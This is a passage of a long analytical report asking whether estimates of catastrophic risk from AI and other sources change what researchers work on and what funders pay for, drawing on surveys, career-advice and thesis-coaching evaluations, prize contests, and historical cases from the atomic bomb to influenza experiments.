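
Imagine 1,000 new doctoral students, 100 of whom already think that AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Thirty of the worried students choose a thesis on AI safety, and so do nine of the other 900. None of the students later changes their mind about the risk or switches fields. A survey ten years later would find that 77% of the safety researchers (30 of 39) were worried, compared with 7% of everyone else (70 of 961).

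In this example, the students' beliefs about the risk influenced their choices. But those beliefs didn't come from a published estimate, and publishing a new one wouldn't necessarily lead more students to choose safety. The 30% of worried students who chose it might have been unusual in having cared about the subject since they were teenagers. If a table of estimates persuaded the other 900 students that the risk was 10%, perhaps only 2% of them would switch to safety.

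In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed people who worked on long-term questions about AI. He contacted staff at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations, and 44 people answered. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% overall, but 70% among people who said they worked at MIRI.

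Another group surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations at about the same time. The participants' median estimate was 10%, although it covered existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, including deliberate misuse, which should have made their answers higher. Only about 2% of those who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with 19% in Bensinger's survey. The second survey was also multiple choice, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have led participants to think a low answer was normal.

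The table puts these medians next to some from Karger's 2022 tournament, which Grace and colleagues also report.

| Who answered | Outcome they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI staff in Bensinger's survey | A drastically worse future from AI that doesn't do what people intended | 70% |
| Everyone in Bensinger's survey | The same | 30% |
| The 75 people in the other survey | Existential catastrophe from AI | 10% |
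| General existential-risk experts in the tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI experts in the tournament | The same | 3% |
| Nuclear and biological-risk experts in the tournament | The same | 2% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | The same | 0.38% |

The outcomes get narrower further down the table, so the estimates would fall somewhat even if everyone agreed. The three expert groups in the tournament were also small, and their ranges of uncertainty overlap. But in general, the people whose jobs depend most on the danger being real give the highest estimates.

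This could be because they know more about it. Or MIRI, which has argued for years that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, may mostly attract and hire people who agree. Or people may join with moderate views and pick up higher estimates from their colleagues, as Marta did when she took the job at the biosecurity institute. All three are probably true to some extent, and a survey taken on one day can't separate them. Only three people in Gates's sample were already working on alignment. All three accepted both arguments and expected very capable AI within 50 years, but Gates had no record of what they thought before they started.

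Self-selection can have a large effect on a group's risk estimates even when nobody has to change jobs to join it. Before the Harvard event began, the audience's median estimate was about ten times AI researchers' median answer to a similar question in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several likely reasons, starting with the audience's choice to attend and including two more years of AI progress and a change in the question's wording.

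To find out whether high risk estimates lead researchers into safety work or result from it, someone would have to ask students for their estimates before they chose a topic and then follow them for years. If those who later joined safety groups had given high estimates from the start, that would point to self-selection. If their estimates rose only after they joined, the job would be the more likely cause.

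### The same estimate, opposite actions

Even when a belief changes what someone does, the direction of the change may be hard to predict. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026) describes a series of video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. He stays at the company because he believes his work directly reduces the risk, and says he would otherwise leave. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight.

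Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who both worked at Anthropic, warned publicly about existential risk. Coxon resigned, while Hubinger stayed to work on alignment.

They aren't necessarily disagreeing about the risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and is considering a job on a company's safety team. She expects her work to remove one part in 100,000 of that risk. But good safety research might also make the company's products more attractive and help it to move faster, and she thinks this would add one part in 200,000. If she takes the job, the chance of extinction falls by:

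10% × (1/100,000 − 1/200,000) = 0.00005%

That is five in ten million, or 4,000 lives on average among the eight billion people now living. Her friend agrees about the 10% but thinks the two effects are reversed, so taking the job would lead to 4,000 deaths on average. If both raise their estimate to 20%, each figure doubles to 8,000, making her more determined to join and her friend more determined to stay out. No risk estimate could settle their disagreement, because it is about what the job would do.

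People also have other reasons to believe that their own job helps. Safety researchers at these companies earn a lot of money, and it would be uncomfortable to think they were making things worse. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. People who have left have an interest in believing that leaving was right. The series is also a poor guide to how common either choice is. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made it, found people through its own contacts and ended up with too many members of safety teams. SMARTmania reports that it had published only 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded.

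The effect of a risk estimate is hard to measure because the same estimate can lead researchers to make opposite choices. If it led ten safety researchers to join AI companies and ten others to resign from them, a study that counted only safety researchers at AI companies would find no change, even though the estimate had affected twenty careers. A study that counted publications might find a decrease, because someone who leaves research to campaign for regulation stops publishing.

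### Climate researchers on aeroplanes

Climate scientists have had decades to act on what they know about a global danger. In *Use of aviation by climate change researchers*, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 1,400 academics and found that climate researchers flew more than researchers in other fields, especially among professors. Climate researchers were also more likely to have taken steps to reduce their flying or to offset it by paying for emission cuts elsewhere.

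Few people are better informed than these scientists, so ignorance can't explain why they fly. Conferences, fieldwork and international projects help their careers and are hard to take part in without flying. Buying a carbon offset is a much smaller sacrifice than giving those up. Marta did something similar when she added a paragraph about catastrophic pandemics to her grant application and continued the same experiments.

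The comparison with existential risk is limited because flying is a habit, and climate researchers have already made the change that research-priority organisations care about most, by working on the problem. Some may also reasonably think their research will prevent more emissions than their flights cause. But the finding does show that people can sincerely worry about a danger and still do whatever their job rewards.

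Dablander and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change engagement of scientists*, surveyed 9,220 scientists in 115 countries across all disciplines. Many said they had changed their own lifestyles because of climate change, but fewer had taken part in advocacy or activism. Dablander and colleagues explain this with a two-step model, in which scientists must overcome intellectual and practical barriers to become willing to engage, and then further barriers to do so. Gates's interviewees described both intellectual and practical barriers. Some weren't convinced that the problem was theirs, and others were interested but had no suitable project. Neither climate survey tested whether a probability of existential catastrophe would change what scientists did, so the surveys are relevant only to how belief in general relates to action.

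### How large a study would have to be

An experiment could repeat Gates's interviews and add a control group. Half the researchers, chosen at random, would have the same conversation about the dangers of AI, and the other half would talk for as long about something else, such as the reliability of peer review. Six months or a year later, the experimenters would compare how many in each group had done something new.

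Some people in the control group would have done something new anyway. Suppose this was 10%, and the conversation about AI raised it to 15%, the figure that Gates found. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, each group would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The middle bracket measures how much the results would vary by luck. The difference between the groups is squared, so halving it would roughly quadruple the number of people needed.

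The study would therefore need about 1,360 researchers, fourteen times as many as Gates interviewed. At 50 minutes each, the interviews would take more than 1,100 hours, and one person working at Gates's pace would need over two years to finish them. With the original 97 researchers split into two equal groups, Gates could have reliably detected an effect only if the interviews had raised the share taking a new action from 10% to about 33%.

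A cheaper version could use an existing survey. AI Impacts had 1,580 respondents in its latest round and 2,778 in the one before. It could show published risk estimates to a random half of respondents at the end of the survey, then look up everyone's papers, jobs and grants two or three years later. The researchers wouldn't have to answer any more questions, so few would drop out, and nobody could overstate the survey's effect on them out of politeness. Someone who didn't know which group each researcher was in could judge whether their work had changed, counting resignations and moves into policy as well as new safety papers.

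This would finally test the effect of the estimates themselves. But a few percentages at the end of a questionnaire would probably influence people much less than an hour of conversation, particularly since the control group would also have just answered questions about extinction. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in the share who changed their work would take about 3,800 people in each group, more than the last two AI Impacts surveys could provide combined.

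## What research-priority organisations did with the estimates, and what changed

Research-priority organisations have spent years trying to get people to work on the largest risks, and some have published their results. 80,000 Hours and Effective Thesis advise people on what to work on. The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy made grants, and both also offered prizes to anyone who could change the funders' views on the risk from AI.

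A risk estimate influences a decision if a different estimate would have led to a different decision. Otherwise it only helps to justify what the staff would have done anyway. Outsiders often can't tell which happened, because organisations seldom say what they would have done if the estimate had been different.

### Why 80,000 Hours turned to AI

80,000 Hours publishes a ranked list of the world's most pressing problems and judges each problem's size partly by the chance of a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours (2025), a review of its work from 2023 to mid-2025, reports that it has reordered the list to match the current views of researchers who study global catastrophic risks. The review gives no probabilities for the problems, so readers can't see which estimates put one problem above another.

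Asking the people who have studied these risks most makes sense, but it can become circular. Suppose the list persuades a student to work on AI safety, and five years later 80,000 Hours asks researchers in that field how to order the list. The student's opinion would then count as support for the ranking that produced it.

AI has been the organisation's top priority since 2016. In early 2025 it decided to focus its new work on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do almost any job as well as a person. It would do little or no research on careers in other fields, though it would keep its old articles online.

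80,000 Hours (2025) attributed the change to an earlier expected date for AGI, which it said could plausibly arrive by 2030, "much sooner than most of us would have predicted 5 years ago". It also wanted to influence the technology before governments and companies settled on laws and norms. In the announcement, it mentioned "significant risks" and how little work people had done on them, but it gave no probability of catastrophe and didn't claim that the danger had grown.

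An earlier date for AGI can change what someone should do even if the risk stays the same. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2025 will finish in 2030. That leaves twenty years for research before AGI if it arrives in 2050, but none if it arrives in 2030, in which case the student would have done better to take a job straight away.

However, the expected arrival date of AGI does affect any risk estimate with a deadline. Suppose AGI would bring a 15% chance of existential catastrophe whenever it arrived. Someone who raises their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 from 5% to 30% also raises their estimate of the risk from AGI that arrives by 2030 from 0.75% to 4.5%, without thinking the technology any more dangerous.

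The 2025 decision therefore depended on the high risk estimate, since an earlier date for something harmless would hardly matter, but the estimate hadn't changed. Many of the staff already thought AI was the most important problem. It is harder to say whether an estimate made AI the top priority in 2016.

80,000 Hours described the change as a bet. One reader objected, saying it should start the AI work under a new name and keep the old service for people interested in other problems. The reader argued that if AI might transform the world within five years, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics needed to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. A staff member replied that the organisation had to decide how to use its existing staff and website. Work on pandemics would still qualify if it helped the arrival of AGI go well.

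Marta could therefore still read the articles on pandemics, but she would find less new research on careers like hers. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the fields it was leaving would become more neglected, and said it hoped somebody would start a similar service for biosecurity and nuclear security.

### What 80,000 Hours counted

80,000 Hours reports these results for the three services that most directly help people find work.

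| Service | Amount of work | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Career advice by call | 1,317 calls in 2024 | Average usefulness of 6.03 out of 7 |
| Job board | 5,498 vacancies in 2024 | 142 people known to have found an opportunity that year |
| Lists of candidates for employers | 491 searches since 2023 | 24 known placements in which the search made some difference |

None of these figures measures how many researchers changed topic. The 142 opportunities include volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. The organisation thinks the job board's true total could be up to three times higher, because people report late or not at all. But some people would have found the same opportunity without the board, so the number whose careers it changed could also be much lower.

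The 24 placements are better evidence, because the staff looked for signs that the search had mattered. In 15 cases that the review describes more fully, the employer hadn't been considering the candidate and the candidate hadn't applied, so the list probably did bring them together. But an engineer who moved from one AI safety group to another would pass the same test, even though the subject of their work had barely changed. The placement could also happen without anyone having seen a risk estimate.

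Reaching people is much easier than changing their careers. The 80,000 Hours video about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly, had 5.1 million views by the time of the review. The organisation also spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, then cut back when an internal analysis suggested that the advertisements weren't attracting enough of the most promising users for the money. A reader of an earlier fundraising appeal had quoted the organisation's own guess that its impact per staff member was showing diminishing returns.

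In a 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement, 34% of respondents named 80,000 Hours among the largest influences on their ability to do good, second only to personal connections. However, people who read the website and weren't persuaded are unlikely to answer a survey of the movement. The organisation also publishes stories of people who changed their plans, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, but these don't show how many readers didn't change theirs. According to the review itself, it is also framed more positively than a longer one would have been.

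80,000 Hours could get much better evidence by holding a lottery for advice among applicants who only just met or missed its standard, then comparing the winners' jobs with the losers' two years later. It received 9,444 applications for advice in 2024, about seven for every call. The comparison would need about 680 people in each group, the same number as a controlled version of Gates's interviews. It would measure the effect of the advice as a whole. To isolate the effect of risk estimates, the advisers would have to discuss them with a random half of the winners.

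### Effective Thesis and the choice of a first topic

David Janku founded Effective Thesis in 2017 to steer students towards problems that the effective altruism movement considers important, including existential risk, animal welfare and global development. It mainly targeted students who were going to become researchers anyway. In its *Impact Evaluation* (2021), the organisation explained that it hoped to influence whole careers through the choice of thesis, because researchers tend not to move far from their first topic.

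The study it cited for this, by Jia, Wang and Szymanski, described how scientists' interests change, but not what happens after an adviser intervenes. A student who took up influenza research because an adviser recommended it might leave the field sooner than one who was already interested in the subject.

At first the project listed specific topics on its website and left students to find one that suited them. In 2018 it switched to coaching, usually one call of about an hour with a volunteer researcher in the area. An early report by Effective Thesis found that prescribing a specific topic "doesn't work very well in the current setting". Students benefited more from a general direction for their discipline and from advice on academic careers.

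Yet specific ideas seemed to matter most when the advice changed a student's plans, and the main obstacle was that coaches' suggestions weren't specific enough. Both findings make sense if students need a question that fits their skills, their supervisor and the time they have. A public list will rarely contain such a question, and a volunteer may struggle to think of one in an hour.

In the first five months of coaching, 111 people applied. Janku couldn't help about a third of them, or found their applications very weak, and another third stopped replying. The remaining third received coaching and had a follow-up interview with him. On average, they rated its usefulness at 7.3 out of 10 and attributed about half of the change in their plans to it. They may have rated it generously because they were speaking to Janku, who had founded the project.

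The organisation later evaluated itself on a larger scale in the 2021 report and in Effective Thesis' *Activities and Impact Evaluation*, which covers the year to June 2022.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People who received the survey | About 104 | 549 |
| People who replied | 44 (42%) | 97 (18%) |
| Effect on topic | About a third of respondents named it as the main benefit | 8 of 15 new "high-impact cases" mentioned it |
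| Longer-term effect | 4 of 12 people credited the service with over half of a career change | 19 of 36 selected cases still showed an influence about a year later |

In 2021, about 15 of the 44 survey respondents named the choice of topic as the main benefit of Effective Thesis. More than half of those 15 thought they would have had at most a 40% chance of changing direction without the service. So at least eight people, or about 8% of those who received the survey, probably changed topic because of it. This is a respectable result for a cheap service if the students were right about what they would otherwise have done.

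Many of the changes were not directly related to existential risk. By 2021, Effective Thesis had a list of the 36 students it had helped most. About nine were working on AI or biosecurity. Ten were in global priorities research, which studies which problems matter most, and four were in animal welfare.

The 2022 evaluation estimated a much larger effect by scaling up from nine students who had applied in the past year and whom the service had helped a lot. It multiplied the nine by five because only about a fifth of the more engaged users had replied, and by three because only a third of the students had reached their thesis deadline, which gave 135 students. In earlier cases, 53% of short-term effects had lasted, so it estimated that 71 of the 135 would show a lasting effect. With a budget of $160,000, this came to about $1,200 for each short-term case and $2,250 for each lasting one.

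Multiplying by five assumes that students who ignored the survey had gained as much as those who answered it. Effective Thesis conceded that this probably made the total too high, and a year earlier it had guessed that the programme had little impact on people who didn't reply. If that guess was right, the total should be 27 short-term cases and about 14 lasting ones, at roughly $5,900 and $11,000 each. Those costs would still be far below Myers's $4 million, but his figure was for established scientists, not students who had asked for help.

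Most of the students already agreed with their advisers. About 60% of users in 2022 had spent considerable time on effective altruism before they applied. In the 2021 evaluation, 26% of all applicants had never heard of the movement, but none of the 36 students on the list came from that group. Of these newcomers, 47% dropped out before their first call, compared with 26% of all applicants.

The service therefore worked best for people who already thought these problems mattered and needed help acting on that belief. In 2022, students found coaching most useful for meeting people and getting career advice, and less useful for choosing or refining a topic. One student in the evaluation won a place on a fellowship that a coach had suggested, and gave Effective Thesis 10 out of 10 for its career advice. The coach's suggestion may well have led to the fellowship, but the student was interested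 in AI alignment before applying for coaching.

Koen Schoenmakers's story supports the claim that the service led to opportunities, but not the theory that a thesis decides a career. Schoenmakers found a research agenda on the website and based an undergraduate philosophy thesis on it. The site also led to work with a Stanford group, some of it on biosecurity. Schoenmakers then accepted a doctoral place in moral psychology at Harvard.

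Neither evaluation had a comparison group or reported how likely students thought a catastrophe was. Risk estimates may have influenced which topics Effective Thesis recommended, but the students got suggestions, contacts and help with applications. Their answers also affected the organisation's income. Its page for applicants, *Apply for coaching*, said that the service was free and that the organisation particularly appreciated feedback about how it had helped, for use in future funding applications, so students probably knew that favourable answers would be useful.

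Effective Thesis has since gone back to offering specific topics, with more support. Since 2025, students have been able to apply for a three-month fellowship on a project that staff have already checked, and develop it into a thesis with an expert mentor (Effective Thesis, 2025). *Make your thesis matter* also advertises individual advice, volunteer internships and an eight-week course on choosing between topics. The subjects include AI safety, biosecurity, global health and animal welfare.

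A mentor and a ready-made project should solve the problem that made the original list fail, but they also make it harder to learn why a student changed topic. If Marta's doctoral student took a fellowship on engineered pandemics, it might be because the risk seemed high, because the mentor was famous, or because the project was ready to start. Effective Thesis' *Our mission* reports more than 2,000 students supported and more than 500 coached, and a recent group on the course gave it 9.5 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it. These figures don't show why students changed topic, or even whether they did, since a student could recommend the course and still write the thesis they had planned.

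### A price on changing an estimate

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published three of its beliefs about AI and offered large prizes for changing them.

| Belief | Estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, humanity will go extinct or lose much of its potential through losing control of it | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
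| People will develop AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| People will develop AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |

Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund, provided the estimates and described them as odds at which he would be about equally willing to bet either way. He thought Carlsmith's step-by-step probabilities were reasonable, though perhaps a little low overall. The fund said better answers would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars, and admitted that its work on AI might be "a misguided sideshow".

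Few funders have said so clearly which numbers would matter to them. The thresholds were also surprisingly close to the original estimates. A change of slightly more than a factor of two would have been enough to cross one, which is within the margin of error Ord gave for his own figures. If the 15% applies equally to AGI that arrives by 2043, Beckstead's estimates imply a 3% risk from such systems (20% × 15%). That risk would be 0.7% if both estimates were at their lower thresholds and about 16% if both were at their upper ones.

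The fund didn't explain what it would pay for at each of those levels. Even at 7%, AI might have remained its first priority, with a smaller budget or different projects. Because the fund had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI, entrants could reasonably doubt that it would admit a mistake. It therefore arranged for a panel of superforecasters to check its decisions. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund disagreed, the fund would still pay at least $200,000.

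The contest never showed whether a new estimate would have changed the grants. The fund's stated policy was to use the estimate as an input, but FTX went bankrupt within two months and the fund's team resigned before they could follow that policy. Beckstead wrote that it was now very unlikely that anyone would receive a prize.

The prize money changed what at least one person worked on. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised a replacement contest so that the entrants' work wouldn't go to waste. A reader called porby, who had a part-time grant for AI safety, replied that he would have been extremely unlikely to write his entry without a financial incentive. He had taken the time from his other business, so the entry was extra work on AI. This is one person's self-report, but he attributed the work to money rather than to a higher estimate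 of the risk.

### What Open Philanthropy learned

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran the replacement contest, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. It asked how likely people were to develop AGI by 2043 and, if they developed it by 2070, how likely they were to suffer an existential catastrophe by losing control of it (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Entrants didn't have to push an estimate past a threshold. The judges, all staff members, gave two-thirds of the weight to how far an essay changed their beliefs and one-third to how well it clarified the underlying ideas.

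Before the contest, the judges' own estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%, so the organisation's grants were not based on a single estimate that an essay could correct.

The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that most of the winning essays argued that AGI was further away or less dangerous than the organisation's published work suggested. In one of the two first-prize essays, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that long-term interest rates weren't high enough to suggest that investors expected AGI within 30 years. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, which should push interest rates up.

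Some readers replied that this showed only that investors hadn't taken AGI seriously, which everyone already knew. Another pointed out that hopes of large profits from AI might push interest rates down by leading people to invest more. The essay is still useful to someone who trusts markets, because it shows that they have to choose between that trust and a belief that AGI is close.

A third-prize essay by Alex Bates reached a low estimate of the risk partly because of how it averaged survey answers. It converted the answers into odds and took their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values. If three people put the risk at 1%, 10% and 50%, the ordinary average is about 20%. Their odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1, and the geometric mean of those is about 0.104, which converts back to a probability of 9.4%. The ordinary average is more than twice as high, though both figures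 come from the same three opinions. A change of that size might have won $500,000 from the Future Fund, even without any new evidence about AI.

One reader thought Bates should have used the ordinary average, which would have given 9.7%. Another defended the geometric mean because it has performed best in past forecasting. But this second reader objected that the essay treated people's answers about successive steps as independent, when someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others.

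In the discussion after the results, Schukraft wrote that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He explained that choosing sceptical winners didn't mean the judges were sceptical, because the contest had asked for the best challenges to the organisation's views. Another reader asked whether any judge had changed an estimate, and by how much. No known published account answers that question or connects the essays to a change in grants.

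Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its view of AI. It had also recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research. Open Philanthropy probably wanted more than numbers to support its existing plans, since it paid for a study in which the superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI was so low.

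However, a funder can take such a figure seriously and still rank AI first, as the superforecasters did among the causes of extinction. If there is an even chance of AGI by 2070, the most sceptical judge's 5% implies a risk of about 2.5%, 25 times Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

The absolute size of the risk matters more, as it did for Marta, when a funder has to divide its money between AI and problems such as malaria. Some of Open Philanthropy's global health staff helped to judge the contest, but the published results don't show whether the essays affected how the organisation divided its money.

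## Cases in which researchers stopped or redirected work because of a catastrophic risk

Career advice and prize contests have mostly influenced students and essay writers. Occasionally, established researchers have had to decide whether to continue their own work because of a possible catastrophe, or have taken up new work to prevent one. Five cases are documented well enough to compare: the atomic bomb, asteroids, influenza experiments, mirror bacteria and AI. For each, we need to know whether there was a numerical estimate of the risk, who produced it, what researchers did, and whether funding or regulation, rather than the estimate, changed their work.

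### The atomic bomb and the air

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the explosion might heat nitrogen nuclei in the air enough to fuse. If the energy released made the neighbouring air fuse as well, the reaction could spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, crossed the country to discuss this with his superior, Arthur Compton.

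Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, recalled in an interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he had calculated the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said in 1982 that he had never believed in the danger and wouldn't have bothered to make the trip in Oppenheimer's place.

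Fusion could spread through the air only if the hot air gained energy from it faster than it lost energy as radiation. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a secret 1946 report and called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". Wiescher and Langanke explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that the loss was always greater, so the reaction would die out. However, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three estimated it from the size of the nucleus. They wrote the report a year after the first bomb test, although Bethe insisted that the physicists had settled the question before the test.

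In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton about the Manhattan Project. According to the passage, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had exceeded about three in a million, but calculation put it slightly lower. If Buck's account is accurate, a risk estimate decided whether one of the largest research projects of the war went ahead.

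The figure Buck attributed to Compton for the chance of igniting the atmosphere probably did not come from a calculation. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce it, and the 1946 report contains nothing from which to derive a probability. Kent thinks Compton did give Buck the figure, because he never corrected her. When Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and thought it was far too large. Bethe had written in the 1970s that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probabilities.

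Bethe seems a little too certain, given the missing measurements. As with the later safety cases for particle colliders, any risk came mostly from the chance that the calculation contained a mistake, and Compton's figure doesn't measure that chance either.

If the figure is read as the risk Compton would accept, three in a million comes to about 7,000 deaths on average, since about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. That might have seemed acceptable to someone who expected the bomb to shorten the war, though Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Kent calculates that a limit consistent with official policy on radiation hazards would be about one in a million billion per year, even if the lives of future generations counted for nothing, so Compton's limit was about three billion times higher.

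The figure has also changed in the retelling. An addendum to Bethe's interview with Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is one-ninth of three in a million.

The physicists checked the danger and carried on, but the worry redirected some research later, when the United States began to test much larger bombs. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Nitrogen turned out to fuse even less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who took the measurements, later said that for security reasons nobody had directly explained what they were for. Fear of a catastrophe led the government to pay for the accelerator and so determined what Zucker worked on, though he neither shared the fear nor knew about it.

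### Asteroids

Planetary scientists had a much better risk estimate. *Dealing with the impact hazard* (Morrison, 2002) describes two ways to estimate how often asteroids of a given size hit the Earth. Scientists can count craters on the Moon, which record the average rate over billions of years, or count the asteroids that now cross the Earth's orbit. If the two methods roughly agree, that is good evidence for both.

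The early estimates were very uncertain. Chapman and Morrison, in *Risk to Civilization*, report that some members of a 1981 workshop put the chance of an impact that would destroy civilisation at about 1 in 100,000 a year, but thought it might be as high as 1 in 3,000 or as low as 1 in 10 million. Chapman and Morrison compared the middle figure to risks that governments already regulated, and found that someone was 5,000 times more likely to die in such a catastrophe than from exposure to a common industrial solvent at the legal limit. Yet they complained that, years after the workshop, people had hardly discussed the danger of impacts.

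By the early 1990s, scientists put the chance of a collision with an asteroid more than 1.5 kilometres across at about one in several hundred thousand a year, and thought it might kill a quarter of humanity. At 1 in 300,000, a person's chance of dying this way is 1 in 1.2 million in a given year, or about 1 in 18,000 over 65 years. Ball told readers of the *Independent* that they were as likely to die in an impact as in an aeroplane crash. The comparison is fair for one person, but aeroplane crashes kill some hundreds of people every year, whereas an impact would kill more than a billion at once, about once in several hundred thousand years.

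The estimates also showed astronomers which asteroids to look for. In *The Impact Hazard*, Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993) estimated the danger separately for impacts of different energies. Objects with energies below 10 megatons pose almost no risk because few get through the atmosphere. Objects a kilometre or more across are much rarer but could affect the whole planet, so a search for them would cover most of the risk of a global disaster. Morrison led an international team that proposed such a search, called Spaceguard, using six ground-based telescopes around the world. Carl Sagan supported it, and he and Steven Ostro argued that assessing the danger better was well worth doing because it cost so little.

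Morrison's estimates call for some caution because he used them to recommend a search that would benefit his own field. Most people who estimate the risk from AI are in a similar position. But sceptics could check Morrison's estimates by counting craters.

Two events helped advance the proposal. In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres across passed fairly close to the Earth, and nobody noticed until it had gone by. Congress asked NASA to study the problem the following year. In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre across within ten years. By 2004 astronomers had found well over half of an estimated 1,100 (Chapman 2004, *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*), and in 2011 NASA announced that they had found more than 90%.

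Once astronomers find an asteroid, they can calculate its orbit and check whether it will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Suppose the risk from large asteroids before the survey was 1 in 300,000 a year, or about 1 in 3,000 per century. If astronomers find 90% of them and none is on course to hit, the only remaining risk is from the other 10%, and the risk for the century falls to about 1 in 30,000. Ord's figure for an existential catastrophe is even lower, at one in a million, partly because most of these impacts would leave survivors.

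Asteroids are the best case for using estimates to direct research. The estimate came from observations, astronomers learned from it what to look for, and their work then reduced it. But the 1981 estimate had little visible effect for most of a decade, and the survey needed NASA's money. Few people had to change field to work on the survey. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the most productive search of the late 1990s, using telescopes and software they had developed to track satellites.

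### Influenza experiments

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made bird influenza viruses that could spread between mammals. They wanted to learn whether such viruses might one day arise in nature. Critics feared an accident or deliberate misuse, and an American advisory board asked journals to leave out some details.

In January 2012 about forty influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, and they resumed the work in 2013. In the announcement they gave no probability of an accident and didn't say the risk was too high. They defended the experiments and said governments and the public needed time to discuss them. They seem to have stopped to protect the research.

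In May 2014, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Alison Galvani calculated that if ten American laboratories did such experiments for ten years, there would be nearly a 20% chance that at least one worker would become infected. That follows from an infection rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year, since 1 − 0.998^100 is 18%. Fouchier replied that they had misinterpreted the published data and that research had never triggered a pandemic. *Virus Experiments Risk Unleashing Global Pandemic, Study Warns*, a press report from the time, gives their answer that a strain of influenza that spread around the world from 1977 had probably escaped in a laboratory accident. That casts doubt on Fouchier's second claim, though one probable escape is weak evidence of how often modern high-security laboratories have accidents.

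That summer, American government laboratories had a run of accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed colleagues to live anthrax, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. In July the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists who wanted to limit the influenza experiments, warned that an infection with one of the new strains could start outbreaks that "would be difficult or impossible to control" (quoted in ZNetwork's *An Accident Waiting to Happen*). In October the US government stopped new funding for experiments of this kind on influenza and two coronaviruses, citing the recent accidents.

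The best-known estimate came after the funding had stopped. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, published it that December, having sent the manuscript to the government's biosecurity advisers a month earlier. In the version that Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) corrected in an erratum, each year of such work in one laboratory has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of killing between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. Multiplying the two low figures and the two high ones gives the expected deaths per laboratory per year:

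0.0001 × 20 million = 2,000

0.001 × 1.6 billion = 1.6 million

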